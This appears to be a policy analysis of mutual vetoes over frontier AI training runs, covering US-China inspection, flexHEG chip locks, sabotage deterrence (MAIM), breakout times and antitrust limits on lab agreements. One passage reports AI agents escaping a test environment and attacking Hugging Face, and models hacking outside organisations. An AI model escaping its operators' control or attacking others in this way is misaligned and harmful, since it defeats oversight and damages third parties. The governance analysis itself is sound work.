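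The burden of inspection would fall mostly on the United States. It has far more computing power than China, so it would have more to open to inspection, and its methods are worth more to China than China's are to it. American companies are already unwilling to give China much more limited access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander think Chinese access to the best American models shouldn't be on the agenda for the government talks.

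Technology could reduce how much secret information the checks reveal. Both sides could encrypt their secrets and load them into a protected part of a chip. A program that both had examined would run the tests there and output only "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. For rival governments, Baker and colleagues also describe a small computing centre with two sets of guards. The inspecting side would supply and protect the machines, and the side under inspection would control what left the building.

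A one-word answer works for questions such as whether a run stayed below 10²⁷ FLOP. It works less well for judging safety, because a good inspector wants to follow up on odd results, and each further answer reveals a little more information. AI inspectors might eventually help, because their operators could erase their memory afterwards, but both governments would first have to trust the same AI system.

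Some precautions need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less of those sites. Governments could also use inspectors from third countries, but an independent body would take time to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services.

### How far trust can replace inspection

An approver that trusts the applicant more can accept a weaker inspection. If the rival in the example had thought the chance of danger was 5% instead of 10%, a clean report from the inspectors who catch 60% would have lowered it to 2.3%, and the run would have gone ahead. The applicant could then have kept more of its secrets.

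Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) examines how states build such trust. Promises do little, because a government that planned to cheat would make them too. Costly signals help because they are sacrifices that only a government with good intentions would find worthwhile. Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of arms concessions that an expansionist Soviet leader would have had little reason to make.

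The earlier example of paired runs shows roughly how large the sacrifice has to be. A government that takes one approval and then refuses everything gains 8. One that intends to keep the bargain gains 3 from each exchange, or 12 over four. A sacrifice of 9 would therefore make sense only for the second government, but it would use up three-quarters of that government's gain. If both sides expected only two exchanges, the second government would gain just 6, so any sacrifice large enough to deter the first would also deter the second.

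A government might reassure a rival about its intentions by opening some of its own data centres to inspectors first, or by delaying a run that it could have started. These steps would be weaker evidence of its competence, and a developer with good intentions can still train a dangerous model by mistake. Trust in the applicant's motives would therefore reduce the need to look for undeclared runs more than the need to examine the safety of declared ones.

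### The case for acting in parallel instead

Joint approval demands so much that some specialists think the United States and China shouldn't aim for it. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. The two would share ways of testing for dangerous abilities and explain how they regulate their companies. He considers trust between them "both unrealistic and unnecessary", and would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

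Sheehan does want the talks to build a kind of confidence. An American official can't simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk seriously, but a detailed conversation often shows whether the other side has thought about the problem and begun to work on it. Such a conversation would reveal competence, which costly signals don't, and would require much less disclosure than an inspection. Sheehan would share information that helps safety far more than it helps capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably qualify, even if the recipient were an adversary.

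He also thinks the United States should refuse if China offers to do more about safety only in return for looser chip controls, because a government that treats safety as a concession won't do it well. This is a reasonable worry about joint approval too. A laboratory that wrote safety plans mainly to get past a foreign inspector might put more effort into the document than into the safeguards.

MacCarthy and Schonander take the same approach and object to treating the talks as arms control. They think red lines and limits on releasing models should come, if at all, only after a long period of building confidence. Their precedent is a 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi both said that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither made its own policy depend on the other's. Even modest talks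 can stray from their subject. At a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

Acting in parallel works well when a country benefits from its own caution even if its rival does nothing, as when it keeps its own models from attacking its own power grid. It works less well when caution means falling behind. As the first bargaining example showed, a developer thinking only of itself will do some runs that leave the two countries worse off overall. Better testing would help each government estimate the risk of an accident, but it wouldn't give either a reason to cancel such a run, because the developer gains and the other country bears part of the risk.

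Countries also need some assurance before they restrain themselves unilaterally. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. If only one country secures its systems, it still faces the danger from the other's and has weakened its own industry. Its leaders would want to know what the rival was doing before they accepted that loss, even without a treaty or veto. They could learn some of this through the talks that Sheehan describes, but those talks can't rule out undeclared runs. Sheehan accepts that his approach may prove insufficient and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

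In the short term, the two approaches have more in common than their supporters' arguments suggest. Joint approval would need tests that both countries' experts accept, and experts who already know each other's methods, and parallel talks could produce both. The nuclear statement is a poor guide to the next step, because either president might want a larger training run. Neither wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear strike, so neither had much reason to check on the other.

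## What stops a party from training after a refusal?

Inspectors can discover that a laboratory has started a training run its rival refused to approve, but they can't stop it. A refusal is effective only if a lock on the chips blocks the run, the laboratory's government expects a penalty worse than giving up the run, or the rival is able to sabotage the run.

### Chips that need two signatures

The most detailed design for a lock is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could block work that breaks a set of rules. The processors could also exchange authenticated messages to check a job spread across a whole data centre.

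Digital signatures would supply the veto. A government signs a file with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The factory would install both governments' public keys in every guarantee processor. An American run of 10²⁷ FLOP might then go like this:

1. The laboratory writes a licence that identifies the code and the chips, and sets a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and an expiry date.
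2. Washington and Beijing each sign the licence if they approve.
3. The guarantee processors check both signatures, let the job start, and count its operations across all the chips.
4. They halt the job if it passes the limit or the licence expires.

Without Beijing's signature, the training run can't start. Short licences would also let Beijing stop a run partway through by not renewing them, which its inspectors can't do under MIRI's draft.

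In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie consider this kind of targeted veto difficult to build. In a simpler but cruder version, each side's chips would need a regularly renewed operating licence, and the other side could disable many of them by withholding renewal, whatever the chips were being used for.

Neither government would trust a lock that the other had made. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and having the device shut down if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 doctored devices. A secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 100,000 H100s for four months, so inspectors would almost certainly detect an attempt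 to doctor that many. But a thief might need only one doctored device to copy a finished model out of the locked system.

### Two keys for one missile

Britain and the United States once shared control of nuclear missiles in a similar way. Under a February 1958 agreement, the United States supplied sixty Thor missiles, which the Royal Air Force operated from bases in England until the last were retired in 1963. Launching them required a joint decision by the two governments. British crews controlled the launch with one key, and an American officer held a second key that armed the warhead, because American law kept the warheads in American custody. Either country could therefore prevent a nuclear strike with these missiles by withholding its key.

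Britain and the United States were allies facing the same enemy, and they never had to decide whether to fire, so the arrangement is weak evidence of how rivals would use two keys. Both countries also had nuclear weapons that the arrangement didn't cover. A British refusal would have kept sixty missiles on the ground, but the United States could still have attacked with its own bombers and missiles.

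### Chips without locks

A veto enforced by flexHEG would likewise cover only chips fitted with it. The largest known data centre, equal to 1.5 million H100s, could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight days at full speed, and locks on new chips sold elsewhere would not prevent this.

Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records. Governments would register and inspect the chips, and recall some to add locks. They would probably exempt consumer chips, which are hard to recall and awkward to use in large clusters. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install new control software on chips they already have. They also argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so it remains even if those chips become a small share of the total.

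The hardware locks that would block a refused training run aren't ready. Manufacturers already sell security processors, and engineers could adapt open-source designs such as OpenTitan. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests certifying guarantee processors much as similar security hardware is certified under the FIPS 140-3 standard. But Aarne and Petrie expect most commercial designs to be too weak for an agreement between hostile governments. The sealed case is a particular problem because engineers can't formally verify physical defences as they can software.

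Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that secure processors would take two to five years, which means late 2026 to late 2029, but only if governments made an emergency effort. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced one. FlexHEG is still a research design, which negotiators could fund, but an agreement signed in 2026 would need some other means of enforcement in the meantime.

### Who could abuse a shared key

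Governments would need to update the rules on the chips as AI changed. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every approving government signs each update, which expires after perhaps three months. If they can't agree on the next one, the chips lock. Any government could therefore threaten to shut down everyone's chips to get its way on another issue.

One proposal is to let a majority of the governments extend the old rules during a disagreement. That doesn't help when there are only two governments, because a majority would require both. Letting either government extend the rules alone would prevent the other from blackmailing it by refusing to renew them. But a government could then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old, looser ones for some of its own data centres.

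Operating licences raise the same difficulty. If a Chinese chip needs both signatures to do anything, Washington could shut down ordinary Chinese businesses in a trade dispute. If it needs only one, Beijing will sign for its own laboratories and Washington will have no veto. The sensible compromise is to require both signatures for large training runs and at most one for everything else. The chips could also allow some harmless computing, such as work on small clusters, that no government could switch off. Aarne and Petrie like this idea but think it would be very hard to build into the first versions.

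In the worst case, one government secretly finds a flaw in the locks, frees its own chips, and then refuses to sign updates for its rival's chips. The rival's data centres would stop just as the race began again. If the agreement relied only on verification, the rival could start training as soon as it discovered the cheating. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification alone would probably be more stable, provided that it dealt with the risks that led to the agreement.

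### Penalties, and the accused party's vote

Without locks, a government will be deterred from training after a refusal only if it expects a punishment that outweighs its gain from the run. In the earlier example, the applicant gained 8 from its run. If it sees a 50% chance that its rival will carry out a threatened penalty, the penalty has to be greater than 16 to deter it. The applicant has good reason to doubt the threat, since sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them too.

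The most obvious penalty the United States could impose on China for training after a refusal is to cut off its supply of chips. This would do little to stop a run already under way, because the laboratory would have the chips it needed, but it would limit later runs. If other developers kept increasing their training compute fivefold a year, a laboratory that started level with them and added none for a year would be left with runs a fifth the size of theirs. However, the United States already restricts most of this supply. It can threaten to cut off only what it still allows, so each new restriction it imposes for other reasons weakens the threat.

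MIRI's draft agreement gives a government accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then find a violation, demand that the offender give up AI hardware, and call for sanctions. But because the council decides by consensus, the draft as written lets the United States or China block a finding against itself. Either could also block a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) on its own territory.

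The United States and the Soviet Union argued over this problem in 1946. In June, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under it, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. Baruch insisted that no country should use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

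The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first, and he refused to give up the veto. Moscow had reason to worry about giving it up, since the United States had far more supporters in the United Nations and could expect to win most votes on who had broken the rules. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The two governments also disagreed about inspections and who should disarm first, so a compromise on the veto might not have saved the plan.

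A veto over punishment would undermine a veto over runs. If China vetoed an American run, the United States could train anyway and then veto its own punishment, which would make China's veto worthless. A government can therefore consistently demand a veto over runs and reject one over punishment. Even so, no voting rule could make it safe to punish a great power, and Dean Acheson, whose committee had overseen an earlier version of the American plan, thought the punishment clause added nothing to a treaty and would probably put the Soviets off.

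Scher and colleagues' draft agreement lets each country act alone, without the council's approval. A country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It must also say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The other parties promise in advance not to treat a measured attack as a provocation.

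That promise seems unlikely to hold after an air strike. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons. The precedents show that powerful countries will attack a weaker one's programme, but they are little evidence of what the United States or China would risk to stop a training run in the other.

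### A veto without a committee

A country can threaten sabotage without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, for a standoff based on such threats. In such a standoff, if one state appears close to gaining sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project to protect themselves. Each state expects this and so has a reason to hold back. The possible attacks range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

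Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a kind of mutual veto with no application or committee, but using it is dangerous. Under MIRI's draft, a rival can refuse an ordinary run with little immediate consequence to itself. Suppose instead that it must sabotage the run to stop it, and that it rates the risk of retaliation as equivalent to 20 units of harm. It will tolerate a run that it expects to do it 5 units of harm, and act only against one that it expects to do more than 20. MAIM therefore avoids most petty obstruction, but it also gives a country no protection against harmful runs that aren't worth risking a war to stop.

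*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several critics, including some who raised objections about detection. Jason Ross Arnold warned that states can't see their rivals' projects clearly and could be caught off guard by a sudden advance. David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft, argued that AI systems designing their own successors might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier warning line. They also described security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, which makes spying easier. But laboratories have good reasons to improve their security, which would leave their rivals knowing less.

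Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* examined the parallel between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney objected that retaliation would be less reliable than in a nuclear standoff and that attacks would be harder to attribute. The reply was that MAIM depends on sabotaging the project in advance, which works even if nobody knows who did it. That is true of stopping the project, but the victim could still blame the wrong country.

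Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised what may be the hardest objection, as Hendrycks and Khoja report it. A state loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. This argument is close to correct if a failed attempt leaves the state only slightly worse off than halting. Suppose success is worth 8 and sabotage is 80% likely. Trying is worthwhile if the loss from a failed attempt is less than 2, since 0.2 × 8 = 0.8 × 2. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

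Rehman and his colleagues also feared that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja said that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also said that a known sequence of milder steps would give each side warning before the worst ones. This is a fair defence of talking about the threats, but a less convincing one of relying on them, because a government may see a rival's first small act of sabotage as preparation for a larger attack.

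The critics also said that MAIM had no clear red line, meaning a threshold that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja proposed drawing it at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems develop the next generation without people. They added that vague lines can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company could shift from mostly to fully automated research and outsiders might argue for months about whether it had happened.

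Rehman's two co-authors have also proposed approaches that rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the systems behind American AI more resilient, partly so that an attack would not disrupt progress. This conflicts with MAIM, under which states should avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A country whose data centres can survive sabotage has less reason to fear attack, but its rivals also can't use sabotage to stop it from training.

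Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a step towards agreements with inspections, since governments rarely accept such agreements without strong pressure. Aarne and Petrie describe shared control of chip licences as a less volatile version of the same standoff, because either side could stop the other's computing without bombing anything. A country that was behind could use that power to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology.

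### Leaving, and how long a forbidden run takes

A refused country might also try to leave legally. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the departing country must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It can still be attacked after leaving if it works towards superintelligence. It would be very hard to hold the United States or China to those terms, and a government that meant to cheat would give no notice.

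What matters then is breakout time, which is how long a country would need to complete a forbidden run with the chips it has. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal used the same idea and tried to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough nuclear material for one bomb. For training runs, breakout time depends mainly on the number of chips. These figures assume that every chip works at full speed, so real runs would take longer:

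| Computing power available | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Time for 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 3 years | About 32 years |
| 100,000 H100s | About 4 months | About 3 years |
| 1.5 million H100s | About 8 days | About 11 weeks |

The other side has to detect the run, decide what to do and act before training finishes. Suppose detection takes two weeks. The accused government then uses its five days to explain itself, inspectors wait another day to enter the site, and cutting the power or imposing some other measure takes a week. The whole process takes 27 days. A training run on 100,000 H100s would still have about three months left at that point, but one on 1.5 million would have finished almost three weeks earlier.

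A response after training ends is much less useful because a finished model is easy to copy. Its parameters fit on a few disks, so destroying the data centre no longer gets rid of it. Sanctions could still punish the government that trained it, but they wouldn't restore its rival's earlier position.

The rival could also respond by racing, but this works less well the longer the cheat's head start. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a government gains from cheating if *V*(1 − *r*)*w* is greater than 1. Here *V* is the value of winning the race relative to keeping the agreement, *r* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the cheat's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a government gains from cheating only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as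 much, a 56% chance is enough. Quick detection limits the head start and keeps the cheat's chance close to 50%, but it would have to be very quick to deter two governments that value victory that highly.

Negotiators could lengthen breakout time by reducing the number of chips in each country or by moving some to third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them. The researchers chose not to require this because it would also end the safe uses of AI that they want to keep.

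They also mention mutual kill switches, which would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's large clusters. A switch could cut the time needed to act from a week to minutes, though someone would still have to detect the run first. It would also be the most dangerous shared key, because a government that used it by mistake or in an unrelated dispute could not turn the chips back on.

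## Could rival companies approve each other's runs without their governments?

Companies can sign a contract with each other that a court will enforce, which governments can't easily do. If OpenAI promised not to start a large run without Google's consent and then started one, Google could ask a judge for an injunction and damages. But courts don't enforce illegal contracts, and an agreement among competitors to limit what they develop may be illegal in both the United States and the European Union.

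### A committee of competitors

Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that there were "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI agreed that none would start a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP without the consent of the other four. If each of the four independently approved 80% of applications, about 41% would receive all four approvals.

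Payments would also be harder to arrange than between two governments. If a run is worth 8 to the applicant and would cost each of four rivals 1.5, paying each rival 1.8 would leave all five companies better off. But every rival knows the run can't start without its signature. If each holds out for 2.1, the applicant would have to pay 8.4, which is more than the run is worth, so it would give up.

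Refusing also benefits a company sooner than it benefits a government. If a new model would take $100 million a month in subscriptions from each rival, a six-month delay saves each of them $600 million. Only one has to refuse, so the other three benefit without provoking the applicant. Fear of retaliation would restrain a company less if it earned most of its money from something else, such as advertising.

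The committee's decisions would bind only its members. A start-up or a Chinese laboratory could train as it liked and take the customers that a member had hoped to win with a refused run. Each newcomer the five admitted would add another veto. If they instead persuaded chip suppliers to turn newcomers away, they would be organising a boycott, which can be illegal in itself.

### What a court would ask

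Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applied it to a coordinated pause, and the same analysis applies to a committee that can veto training runs.

A court would first ask whether the companies had made an agreement, because section 1 covers only joint action. A laboratory that pauses by itself doesn't break it. A joint-approval contract is plainly an agreement. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notice to the others and penalties for defection, would also prove the agreement in court.

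The court would then choose between two tests. Under the "rule of reason", it weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. It treats a few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal in themselves, without weighing benefits and harms. A promise not to train without rivals' consent looks like a limit on output, since fewer new models would reach the market. The laboratories could reply that their committee approves safe runs and so resembles a body that certifies products. It is hard to predict which view a court would take. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* advises that a court would view an agreement to slow down together very differently from joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

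Safety might not be a defence even under the milder test. In the 1978 Professional Engineers case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineering work worse and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI laboratories, because a catastrophe would hurt people who had never bought anything from them. The laboratories' lawyers would still have to warn them about years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

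American courts have also ruled against competitors who voted down a rival's product in the name of safety. In 1980 a fire-safety association considered whether its model electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside walls. Makers of steel conduit recruited about 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued and won, and in 1988 the Supreme Court rejected the steel makers' claim to immunity.

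A laboratory that refused a rival's run to protect its own sales could face a similar lawsuit. The threat of a lawsuit would discourage bad-faith refusals, which MIRI's draft does nothing to deter. It would also discourage honest refusals, because the laboratory would have to defend its judgment of a model that was never trained.

Article 101 of the EU treaty is more explicit, listing agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" among those it prohibits. Keeping the arrangement informal wouldn't necessarily avoid the prohibition. In March 2026, a senior European Commission official discussing pricing algorithms confirmed that exchanging information or acting in concert can be enough for a violation, even without a formal agreement, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

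Article 101 allows restrictive agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. Its restrictions must be necessary, and it must leave substantial competition in place. The Commission has both allowed and punished agreements between companies to limit technology. In 1999 it allowed makers of washing machines to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because buyers would save on electricity. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Daimler avoided a fine because it revealed the cartel.

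A committee that stopped dangerous runs would have a purpose more like that of the washing-machine makers. But the makers gave up old models in favour of better ones, while the laboratories would be holding back their newest models. The laboratories would also have trouble showing that a veto was necessary if an independent tester could do the same job.

### Stop-and-assist and coordinated pausing

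AI laboratories discussed holding back for one another long before 2026. OpenAI's 2018 Charter expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

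OpenAI's promise to assist a rival project gave nobody a veto. OpenAI would judge whether that project shared its values and was close enough to building AGI, and left the details to later agreements. The promise would also have helped the leader go faster, whereas under joint approval the leader has to wait for its rivals to agree.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no laboratory paused.

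Later that year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme called coordinated pausing. Testers examine a model for dangerous abilities. If it fails, its developer pauses, and other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

Under this scheme a failed test stops the work, so a rival can't block a run just by withholding consent. But a failure at one company can stop its competitors too. A company that is behind might therefore welcome failing a test if that halts a leader with more to lose. The scheme would need a narrow definition of "similar models" to prevent this.

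Alaga and Schuett described four versions, and the legal risk depends on who makes the commitment. A company runs little risk if it pauses voluntarily under public pressure or because a law requires it. An agreement among the companies is the riskiest version. In the fourth, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

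In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a joint evaluation, but only models already available to the public. Lawfare suggests they may have limited it to these for fear of antitrust scrutiny. A joint-approval committee would need access much earlier, while a model was still being planned.

### Who could have stopped a run in 2026?

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*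 (2026). The Associated Press reported another pause at OpenAI in late September. Each company decided for itself when to stop, and neither needed a rival's consent to restart.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that summer asking the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The letter didn't say how pacing would work, so it gave nobody power over a training run. Experts cited by Fortune thought no company could credibly slow down alone, because it might fall behind less cautious rivals.

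On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight describe its three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each laboratory with access much like an employee's. They check safety procedures, report incidents and assess models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common limits. A model that showed a certain dangerous ability would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer could continue. The limits might also cover training compute, the structure of runs and the use of AI to improve AI.
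3. Other governments, including undemocratic ones, join an arrangement with international inspections.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. An embedded evaluator could warn the company or the public about a run, but Holland & Knight mention no power to stop one. The second step could stop runs, because a model that failed its tests could not proceed. Even then, the decision would depend on a common standard rather than a competitor's consent.

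Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei that day. Altman also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. If a committee had needed Zuckerberg's consent to its rules, it might never have started work.

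Zuckerberg signed the White House accord on 29 September, as did senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord asks each company to monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to verify this, submit to an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. It is 308 words long and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter critical of the signatories. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it gives the auditor no stated right to block a run.

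The US government is the only outsider that has restricted the release of AI models. In 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls this effectively a secret licensing system. However, both actions applied to models that had already been trained.

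On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a California judge to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, they argue that the companies are breaking the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's property. If they won, a judge could block training runs, which no rival or regulator had the power to do in 2026.

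### The request for a waiver

Amodei's essay soon led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that public statements by the companies' executives show an illegal agreement to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety.

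The claim looks hard to prove. Executives who publicly praise an essay haven't necessarily promised each other anything, and American law protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation. But the lawsuit was still pending in November, when the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). A written agreement to approve each other's runs would give such plaintiffs much better evidence.

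Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already drafted a broader one, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies agree to delay or limit training solely to reduce listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or AI that escapes its operators' control. They would first have to notify the Justice Department of the specific danger and the planned restriction, but wouldn't need its permission.

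Under this bill, a laboratory would probably have to give a reason for refusing a rival's run, whereas MIRI's draft lets either government refuse without one. If the refused company sued, the others would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that other motives played at most an insubstantial part. The Attorney General could also ask a court to end a restriction that was likely to increase the overall danger, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. These protections against obstruction are useful, but a lawsuit would take much longer than most training runs.

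Senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but no exemption appears to have become law by early December. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Some smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest ones, according to *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS), and a committee of five leaders with vetoes over new models would justify that worry.

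Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too, but many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards under the pretext of safety. Another objected to asking competition agencies to weigh safety against competition, because the agencies have no expertise in safety.

Existing US antitrust guidance doesn't cover joint approval. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that competitors could generally share technical information about cyber threats, but according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, that doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The withdrawn guidelines had protected many collaborations whose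 members together held no more than 20% of a market, but that protection would be little use to a committee of the leading laboratories.

Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, and Stanley Woodward, who runs its Antitrust Division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. But Just Security notes that these reviews often take months. That delay might be acceptable for a committee's founding contract, which needs only one review, but not for each refusal to approve a run. In October the department was reportedly considering new guidance on safety cooperation, but the AI guidance it announced on 3 December covers how prosecutors judge companies' compliance programmes, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

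### What companies do when two owners disagree

Companies already use mutual vetoes in joint ventures that two of them own equally. Neither can outvote the other, so they usually set out in writing beforehand what will happen if they disagree. During a disagreement, the business normally continues under the last budget they agreed on.

When managers can't agree, the first remedy is usually escalation to the two chief executives, who might have thirty days to settle the dispute. This would carry over easily to training runs. It takes little effort, and a chief executive who has to defend a refusal in person may drop a weak one. It won't help if the chief executive ordered the refusal.

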